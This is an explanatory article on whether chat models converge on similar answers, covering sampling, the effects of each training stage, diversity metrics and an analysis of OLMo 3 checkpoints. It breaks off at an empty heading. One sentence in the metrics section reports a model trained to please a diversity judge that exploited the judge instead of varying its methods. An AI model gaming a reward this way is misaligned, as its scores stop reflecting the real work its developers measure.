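# Whether chat models converge on bland average answers, and what this means for public debate

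## What it means for a chat model's answers to converge

Many of the questions people ask chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no single right answer, such as what to call a novel, how to describe time, or whether a city should ban cars. A chat model will often give nearly the same reply each time someone asks such a question, and a rival company's model may well give that reply too. When a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones, researchers call it *mode collapse*, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data. Because so much writing now passes through these models, some critics suspect that public debate is narrowing too.

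Every chat model begins as a *base model*, trained only to predict how text continues. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) prompted both base and post-trained models for a metaphor about time. Because a base model cannot follow instructions, they gave it a sentence to finish: "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ...". The 100 endings they drew from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. They also printed one answer from each of twelve post-trained versions of four models in the openly published OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. All twelve compare time to a river, though one answer is only "Time is a river" and another describes the river as "carving canyons in the soul."

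Twelve single answers are a small sample. West and Potts (2025) collected a larger one in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asking each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 came fairly close to an even spread, with a slight lean towards 7. Four chat versions of the same model all favoured 7 strongly, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time.

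### How a model draws an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random choice, called *sampling*, is why the same question can get different answers. Each choice affects the ones after it, so if the software picks "thief" rather than "river", the rest of the sentence will probably be about stealing.

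*Temperature* is a number, T, that divides every score before the conversion. A token i with score z then has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "river" has a probability of 70% and "thief" 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at 2 it becomes about 60 to 40. At zero the software always picks "river".

Raising the temperature reduces repetition when a model only mildly prefers one answer. Fortier and colleagues trained a small chat model and asked it for metaphors on five topics. The most common metaphor for each topic made up 39% of answers on average at a temperature of 1 and 28% at 1.2, but it was the same metaphor at both temperatures.

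Commercial models can be far more lopsided than that. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It gave A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the scores of the top two options were 14 or more apart, which makes the first over a million times as probable as the second. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only about 0.85. Reducing a gap of 14 to that would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which the second option would still appear only about once in 1,100 draws. A temperature of 17 would also make nonsensical tokens more likely. The setting may also have no effect. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, requested a temperature of zero from 105 models through a commercial service, and for 47 of them the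 request made no difference to the spread of answers.

### What each stage of training does

A base model's output is varied because its pretraining text comes from many writers, and it predicts that text best by spreading probability over the different ways they might continue. Small changes in a prompt's wording can therefore change the output considerably. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, drew random numbers from base models after 100 different lead-ins, some playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") and some formal, and the favoured numbers changed with the lead-in.

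*Supervised fine-tuning* usually comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns to reply to a request instead of continuing it. One version of OLMo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model drew its numbers from nearly the same distribution whatever the wording of the lead-in. That distribution closely matched one the base model had already produced after a particular lead-in.

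*Preference tuning* trains a chat model on raters' choices between two answers to the same request. The raters may be people or other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. Raters normally judge answers without regard to what the model has told other people, so they don't penalise it for telling the same joke to a thousand users. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the convergence to raters' preference for familiar text.

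Many developers add *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test. The model makes an attempt, software checks it, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Base models can give narrow answers even without these stages, if the prompt includes a few words in an assistant's tone. Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of their unfinished sentence about time, and Llama's base model then completed it with a river in 87% of cases. Two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, usually completed it with a thief (85% and 76%). For time, at least, the stock answer was therefore already in the base model. The effect was weaker for some other topics, and for hope no image appeared in more than 34% of completions.

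### One model, many models, and the people who use them

People use the word "convergence" when a single model repeats itself, when different models agree, and when people's writing becomes more similar because they use models. Any of these can happen without the others.

*Within-model repetition* is the similarity among answers that one model gives to the same prompt. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they forbade 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Five other families of models also tended to repeat one number, but those numbers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so a person who asked all of them would still have collected a fair range of numbers.

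*Between-model similarity* means that different models give similar answers, so switching models may not get you a different one. Parikh asked 105 chat models, eight times each in most cases, to name a tree, and 95% of all the answers were "oak". Individual models do depart from the usual answer, sometimes just as consistently. When asked to name a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose gouda in all eight runs, while the usual answer is cheddar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests, reports both repetition within models and similarity between them.

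Similar answers from a chat model make people's writing more alike only if people accept what the model offers. A model with a wide range of ideas could also make essays more alike if it edited all of them into the same style. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a chat model's help produced less varied content, so people do seem to accept enough of what the model offers for this to happen, at least in some settings.

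In all of these cases, one has to decide what counts as the same answer. Identical wording is a poor test. *Ask Again* (2026) compared repeated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found that fewer than one pair in a thousand matched word for word, even though the lists in ChatGPT's answers overlapped heavily. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a more practical rule, which treats answers as collapsed if their content is essentially the same. If a question calls for a list, every list must have the same names. Measures of variety differ mostly in how they turn this judgement into a number.

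### What "average" means

The complaint that chat models give average answers conflates three kinds of answer. Imagine that 45% of a city's residents strongly support a ban on cars, 35% strongly oppose it and the rest are somewhere in between. The most common answer is strong support. The midpoint of opinion is a lukewarm position that few residents hold. A noncommittal answer, such as that there are good arguments on both sides, takes no position.

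Mode collapse in the strict sense leads a model to repeat its most likely answer, which need not be the average one. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to give 1 half the time and 5 the other half, and it gave 1 in all 200 calls, rather than the midpoint of 3. They also had the model play survey respondents with a stated age, income, party and other traits. In 57% of the pairings of a respondent with a question, it gave the same reply in all 50 calls, and that reply could lie anywhere on the scale. Narrowing alone therefore does not explain why a model's political answers would cluster in the middle. If they do, either the middle was already the model's most likely answer or some part of the training pushed its answers there.

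A typical answer need not be bland either. When Parikh asked the 105 models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", an unusual and slightly showy word. Of the 122 words the models gave, it ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text. It becomes a cliché only when so many answers repeat it. Similarly, the image of rivers carving canyons in the soul is ornate but becomes tedious with repetition.

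Bland answers can still differ from one another. Fortier and colleagues also printed twelve answers to a request for a sentence ending in the word "apple". All twelve sentences are different, with mentions of an afternoon snack, a walk through an orchard, a basket and a dessert, but none is memorable. A model could likewise decline to take sides in a hundred different phrasings, and the variety would not make its answers any bolder.

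### Where sameness helps and where it costs

Some questions, such as 17 times 23 or the capital of Australia, have only one right answer, so variety in the answers is unwelcome. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore argues that whether sameness is a fault depends on the task. Some of the variety that training removes is error. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model was right in 56% of attempts and its post-trained reasoning version in 93%. The answers became more alike in large part because fewer of them were wrong.

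Predictability is a direct disadvantage in other tasks. West and Potts had models play hide and seek against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A perfectly random hider would escape about 85% of the time. The larger Llama base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, and Meta's chat version of it in 31%. In a small poetry contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the chat versions seemed to give up originality for pleasantness. Many readers would prefer the pleasant poem. The loss of originality matters more to somebody who wants ten ideas for a story and gets one idea ten times, or to a public that takes its arguments about a contested question from the same few answers. The loss is also easy to miss because, as *Generative AI mode collapse* points out, each output looks good by itself and the problem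 shows only across a large collection.

Even for open questions, more variety is not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as a model's outputs being more alike than the texts they should resemble, and notes that outputs can also be too varied. A figure such as 95% for "oak" therefore needs a reference point. In a survey of American students, 31% named oak first, so people also favour some trees, but much less strongly.

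### Mode collapse and model collapse

*Model collapse* is a separate problem with a similar name. It can occur when developers train a model on an earlier model's output, train the next on that model's output, and so on. Each model learns from a limited sample, so rare material drops out. An answer that comes up once in 1,000 draws on average has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000, and a model trained on a sample without it is unlikely to produce it. Over many rounds, the unusual cases disappear and the models degrade.

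Mode collapse can happen without such a loop. It appears in a single model after one course of post-training, often together with better answers, and the base model still has its variety. But mode collapse and model collapse can look alike. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes a model retrained repeatedly on its own correct solutions. The model became more accurate on the first try, while its chance of finding a correct solution within 20 or 50 tries stayed about the same. The paper treats this as a possible form of mode collapse, since the model lost variety but became more reliable, whereas model collapse would have made it worse.

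A narrow chat model can also make the next one narrower, because its output may end up in the next model's training text. People tend to publish the outputs they like, so the text is filtered before each round of training. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied this filtering mathematically in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. If outputs are selected by the same standard every round, the model tends to converge on the few that meet it best. They proved that selecting by several competing standards can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mixture that includes outputs favored by each standard.

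## How the variety of answers is measured

Researchers can measure how varied a set of answers is by comparing the wording, using software to estimate the meaning, or having a person or a model sort the answers by idea. These methods can disagree about the same set, so a claim that a model has become "less diverse" means little unless readers know which method the researchers used. None of these methods measures how complex the writing is, which readability formulas try to do.

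### Comparing words

Measures of *lexical diversity* usually count runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words in the run. *Distinct-n* pools all the answers and takes a simple ratio:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Because the count pools the answers, repeating a phrase within one answer lowers the score just as repeating it across two answers does.

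Longer texts tend to score lower, since common words keep coming back. *Expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, D, by the number one would expect from random draws. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a version for answers that contain N n-grams in total, when V different n-grams are possible:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{D}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right)}$$

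Suppose a language had 1,000 equally common words. A random text of 100 words would contain about 95 different ones, and a random text of 1,000 words about 632. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 although only the length had changed, while EAD would be about 1 for both. The correction does little for longer runs of words, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word runs and a random text would almost never repeat one.

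*Self-BLEU* compares each answer with all the others, using an overlap score designed for machine translation, and averages the results. A high score means little variety.

### Comparing meanings

An *embedding model* turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Training gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. For two answers with embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

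$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity of two answers can be measured by representing each as a list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The most common measure of *semantic diversity* averages the cosine over every pair of answers. Many papers report one minus that average, so that a higher number means more variety.

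Embeddings can miss disagreement. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. A *language-inference classifier* is better suited to such pairs because it labels whether one sentence entails another (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. A simple score counts +1 for each contradiction and −1 for each entailment, then averages over the pairs.

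Karouzos and colleagues use a scale on which a score above 1.0 means contradictions outweigh entailments. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 stayed above 1.0 even though its answers had become much more alike as measured by cosine similarity. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers reflected different positions or were merely incoherent.

### Counting ideas

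Once somebody has sorted the answers into ideas, each idea i has a share of the answers, p_i. The *effective number* of ideas is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

$$\text{effective number} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The formula gives exactly k when k ideas are equally common, and the result falls towards 1 as one idea takes over. Ecologists use it to measure species diversity. It is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species.

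The *Vendi score* gives an effective number without anyone sorting the answers. One fills a table K with the similarity between every pair of n answers, with 1 for each answer paired with itself, and divides the table by n. Its eigenvalues, λ_i, add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

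The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, the number of answers, when no two have anything in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) proves that the score equals the ordinary effective number when different items have a similarity of zero, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other Hill numbers. When similarity is measured with embeddings, it is rarely close to zero, even between different ideas.

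A third approach is to train a model to judge whether two answers differ in a way that matters. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix.

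The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times. Software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if nothing matches. The score, called distinct-k for k answers, is the number of groups. The software often misjudges whether two answers match, so the count for any one prompt is rough. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not a consistent bias towards "same" or "different".

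A model can also raise its count by writing nonsense, so NoveltyBench has a second score that includes quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8. If answer i has quality u_i, from 1 to 10, then

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

where w_i is the chance that the user gets as far as answer i, and ν_i is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise. Ten copies of a perfect answer would score only 2.2 out of 10. The smallest Llama model in the test gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of 10, but its utility was 2.8. A larger Llama with 5.2 distinct answers reached 3.8.

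### Ten metaphors for time

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time, and eight use a river, one a thief and one a weaver. In a second set of ten, three ideas appear four, three and three times. Suppose also that the cosine similarity is 0.9 between two answers with the same idea and 0.7 between two with different ideas.

| Measure | Split 8, 1, 1 | Split 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common idea | 80% | 40% |
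| Number of different ideas | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Vendi score | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the first set, 28 pairs share an idea, so the mean similarity is (28 × 0.9 + 17 × 0.7) / 45, or 0.82. In the second set, only 12 pairs share an idea, and the mean is 0.75.

The effective number rises by more than half, while the mean similarity falls by about 9%. The mean changes little because it can only range from 0.7, for ten different ideas, to 0.9, for ten copies of one idea. Someone who assumed the scale ran from 0 to 1 would think both sets were very repetitive. A small change in style can also hide the change in ideas. If the answers in the second set shared a template that raised the similarity of different-idea pairs to 0.8, their mean would be 0.83, and they would look no more varied than the first set.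 Mean embedding similarity is therefore a weak guide to how many ideas a model offers.

The other measures also miss information. A plain count of ideas gives 3 for both sets because it ignores how common each idea is. The first set has an effective number of 1.9, close to the 2 that an even split between two ideas would give, although eight of its ten answers are rivers. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, read the effective number together with the share of the most common answer.

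Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate three things people mean by diversity: how many categories there are, how evenly the items fill them, and how different the categories are from one another. They built collections of 10,000 items in which only one of the three varied, and checked whether 21 embedding measures ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to just one of the three. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did fairly well on simulated data, but its rank correlation with the true order was only about half as high on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. On the same sentences, the average correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which builds a network from the embeddings, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Results also depend on the embedding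 model. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness with one model, but reasonable at both with another.

### One model, several models and the pool

Suppose two models each split their answers evenly between a river and a thief. Each has an effective number of 2, and so do their pooled answers. If one model instead always chooses the river and the other always chooses the thief, each has an effective number of 1, but the pooled figure is still 2. The pooled figure therefore can't be used to tell the two cases apart, although a user who sticks to one model would see both answers in the first case and only one in the second.

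Schaeffer and colleagues borrow a solution from ecology, where researchers report the variety inside each plot of a forest, the variation from plot to plot, and the variety of the whole forest. For chat models, the first is the average variety of one model's answers, which is low when there is much within-model repetition. The second is how far apart the models' average answers lie, and it is low when between-model similarity is high. If one measures variety as the mean of one minus the cosine, including each answer's pairing with itself, the parts add up exactly:

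$$\text{pooled variety} = \text{variety within models} + \text{variety between models}$$

This holds when every model contributes the same number of answers and the last term is the spread of the models' average embeddings. Effective numbers do not add up this way.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguish variety among several answers to one prompt from variety among answers to different prompts. Measuring the second kind can reveal habits that measuring the first would miss, such as giving every user's question the same opening.

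### What to compare a score with

A mean similarity of 0.75 could come from a model that repeats itself or from ten people who answered the same question in English. So each score needs a reference point, and which one is used can change the conclusion.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured two possible baselines on the same collection of model answers. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A shared topic, language and conversational style are therefore enough to produce most of the apparent agreement when the baseline is unrelated text. This affects how to interpret studies that count similarity above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, as convergence.

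They also tested how well the cosine identifies answers that share an idea. When they compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that did not, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine about 73% of the time. Guessing would pick the right pair 50% of the time.

The right reference point for a model's variety depends on the question. When a model is asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the reference point is an even spread, which has an effective number of 11. To measure the effect of training, researchers compare the chat model with its base model, and for questions that have right answers, they can also compare the variety of the correct answers alone. To test the claim that chat models narrow human expression, they compare the models with a matched group of people. Zhang and colleagues had eight of the NoveltyBench authors answer 100 of the benchmark's prompts.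 They regard the result as a low estimate of human variety, because all eight worked or studied at one institution.

The sets being compared must also contain the same number of answers. Ten answers can never have an effective number above 10, and a larger sample will usually include more of the rare ideas.

### How length and format distort the scores

Some chat models offer several metaphors when asked for one. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor for time and collected 750 answers, of which 132, all from five of the models, offered several. The effective number of images was 6.2 when every image in every answer was counted, and 1.9 among the 617 answers with a single image. Both figures are correct, but the second measures the variety available to a user who wants one metaphor. The count also depends on how the images are labeled, because coarser labels that merged "ocean"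 and "tide" into "river" would lower it.

A shared format makes different ideas look alike. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, examined correct solutions to mathematics problems. These solutions tend to restate the question, set up the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. On the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped. On problems with more overlap, both a two-word overlap measure and cosine distance were much worse at telling different methods apart.

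Rewording made the measures overstate variety. Lee and colleagues lightly rewrote solutions, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, without changing the method. The rewritten pairs that shared a method then scored as further apart than original pairs with different methods.

Answer length needs to be checked separately, even when variety is measured with embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to encourage originality, the median answer ranged from about three-quarters of its usual length to three times its usual length, depending on the wording. The wording that raised variety the most produced the shortest answers, so extra length could not explain the gain.

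### When wording and meaning move in opposite directions

On a set of creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the lexical score (EAD) rose from 0.23 for OLMo 3's base model to 0.80 for its reasoning version, while the mean cosine distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that used only one of these measures would have reported either a large gain or a large loss in variety, depending on which it used.

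Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap to the trained model using varied words to express much the same content. The lexical score may also add to the gap because it counts repetition within a story as well as between stories. A base model that keeps repeating a phrase will score badly even if its ten stories all have different plots.

Short answers can also express different ideas in mostly the same words, as in "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver". Lexical measures can still support a complaint about style, such as that chat models overuse certain phrases, but they are poor evidence that people are being offered fewer ideas.

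### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, set the standard test for measures of variety. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, varying the content as much as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in meaning, so a good measure should distinguish them.

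Distinct-n did poorly, identifying the type of set only 67% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, even with the best possible cut-off. Guessing would give 50%. Cosine similarity from Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, was right 79% to 90% of the time, and averaged ratings from other crowd workers were right 81% to 95% of the time. All the embedding-based and similar neural measures did substantially worse on a harder collection, chosen so that distinct-n carried no information.

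When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead, distinct-n did better than human ratings. For completions of three-word prompts, its rank correlation with temperature was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Researchers who validate a new measure by checking that it rises with temperature may therefore mainly be testing whether it detects changes in wording.

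Later measures have not clearly closed the gap. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores each answer by how low a probability a language model assigns it when given the other answers. On Tevet and Berant's tests, this measure was 3.7 to 21 percentage points less accurate than Sentence-BERT. *PLDiv* (2026) measures variety from the shape formed by the answers' embeddings. It predicted human ratings well for dialogue replies and prompt completions but less well for story endings.

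Human ratings are also biased. Tevet and Berant noticed in pilot tests that people give low diversity ratings to varied sets of bad text, so they told their raters to ignore quality. The same bias may have affected the ratings in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). People rated one training method's stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and rated them lower for diversity, relative to the other methods, than the automatic score did. Cosine distance also matched the human ranking of the methods less closely than scores from a model trained to rate diversity did.

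Many recent studies use a chat model to judge how varied the answers are. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by method, and it matched their human reference labels on 85% of pairs, while the human annotators agreed with one another on 80%. The evidence that models judge variety as people do is weaker for open-ended text. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a model's judgements were "highly correlated" with people's on 18 prompts, but the scores in the paper have a correlation of only about 0.4. The model and the people did prefer the same system on 16 of the 18 prompts.

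In a much larger comparison, *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored more than 58,000 responses with a model judge, embeddings and n-grams. Here too, the three kinds of measure broadly agreed on which generation methods gave more varied results, but agreed less on individual sets of ten responses. Agreement was weakest between the judge and the n-grams.

A measure can also stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that the judge rated as different. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences but did not use a wider range of methods.

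## Where in training variety is lost: the Olmo 3 models

Many people blame preference tuning, and RLHF in particular, for repetitive chat models, partly because of a mistake about one OpenAI model. In 2022 a much-discussed forum post described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly. Asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there is no one answer and that each person has to decide. Even when the post's author rewrote parts of that reply midway, the model usually came back to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. The post mistakenly attributed this behaviour to RLHF.

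OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, text-davinci-002. According to its documentation, the company had fine-tuned it on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The author published a correction, but by then people already associated RLHF with collapse. A follow-up test compared a base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

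The follow-up test only measured how widely each model spread its probability over the next number. A model can have many plausible options at every word and still write texts that all end the same way. The forum post describes an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally over-trained to write positive text, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) therefore measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished texts in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The text-davinci-002 episode is good evidence that a model can collapse without RLHF, but weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Some users found text-davinci-003's poems even more uniform than text-davinci-002's.

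### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared the two methods under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained a copy of that model further with RLHF, using about 64,000 human judgements of which of two summaries was better. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

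The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and in their embeddings. A language-inference classifier showed no meaningful difference, so their claims may not have been any more alike. GPT-4, which Kirk and colleagues used as a judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries as better. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into a general style.

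Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the raters' taste alone could explain that shared style. For each post, they drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one scored highest by the reward model, which is trained to predict the raters' choices. Summaries chosen this way were no more alike from post to post than ordinary ones, so the shared style must be at least partly caused by training the model towards the reward. Increasing RLHF's usual penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model reduced variety further and also lowered quality, although a larger penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

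This experiment shows that RLHF can remove variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning. It can't show which stage removes more, because the main results do not include the base model. The finding also comes only from a summarization task. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the methods, but suspected their measures did not suit long answers.

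### Thirteen versions of OLMo 3

To find out how much each stage removes, researchers need a copy of the model from before and after it, and most companies do not release these. The developers of OLMo 3 do. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the released copies, or checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used reasoning examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers followed, and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
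- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped the first two stages. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different kinds of reward.

Karouzos and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 15 sets of tasks, most with 500 prompts, and collected 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. The tasks ranged from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested topics. They measured variety with the lexical score EAD, the mean cosine distance between embeddings, a language-inference classifier and the Vendi score. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

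The table gives the change in mean cosine distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones, and 16 from either finished model were as varied as about 1.8. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its variety by 11%, so the low temperature doesn't explain the gap, and the comparison if anything understates how much variety training removed.

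The developers started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's loss after fine-tuning was only 38%, so this second round, on broader data, increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the method, and that developers who want variety should use examples from many different models. That is plausible, but retraining a narrow model may increase its variety whatever the data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to fine-tune the base model directly on the Instruct data.

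DPO then removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct had left, more than a third, but only 4 of Think's 38, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to its usual one, so DPO had little difference to learn from. The two models were also trained on different preference data. Instruct's set was larger and included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, so the variety each model had left before DPO may not fully explain the gap.

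The same reinforcement learning method slightly increased the variety of Think's answers but reduced the variety of Instruct's. The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much. But the RL-Zero models also learned much less, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On the first try, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, about as many as the base model and far fewer than Think.

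### Stories and contested topics

The averages hide a difference between kinds of task. These are the losses at the first two stages for six of the 15, again as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
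| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |

Instruct loses a lot of variety on average during DPO, mostly on summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what code will do. On stories and contested topics, where people have most reason to want variety, most of the loss in both lines happens during supervised fine-tuning.

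Both finished models kept only 37% of the base model's variety on stories (the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6), even though their wording had become more varied. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, still preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A model's preferences in fiction may differ from readers', and Karouzos and colleagues treat these verdicts as supplementary. Instruct's stories already won 93% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning alone. The RL-Zero models kept practically all of the base model's variety on stories and won about half of their comparisons with it.

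The Think and Instruct lines both lost 78% of their variety on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many value-laden ones. By the language-inference score, contradictions still slightly outweighed entailments in Think's answers (1.04) but not in Instruct's (0.95, down from 1.09 for the base model). Karouzos and colleagues read this as a sign that Instruct's answers had converged in position as well as phrasing. But the gap is small, and none of the four measures shows which positions disappeared.

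The loss of variety was more clearly harmful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Think lost 79% of the base model's variety on it without becoming more accurate. Its first answer was right 8.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model. Asking again also helped less with Think, which gave at least one right answer in 16 tries on 19.3% of the questions, versus 28.5% for the base model.

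### Switching the reasoning off

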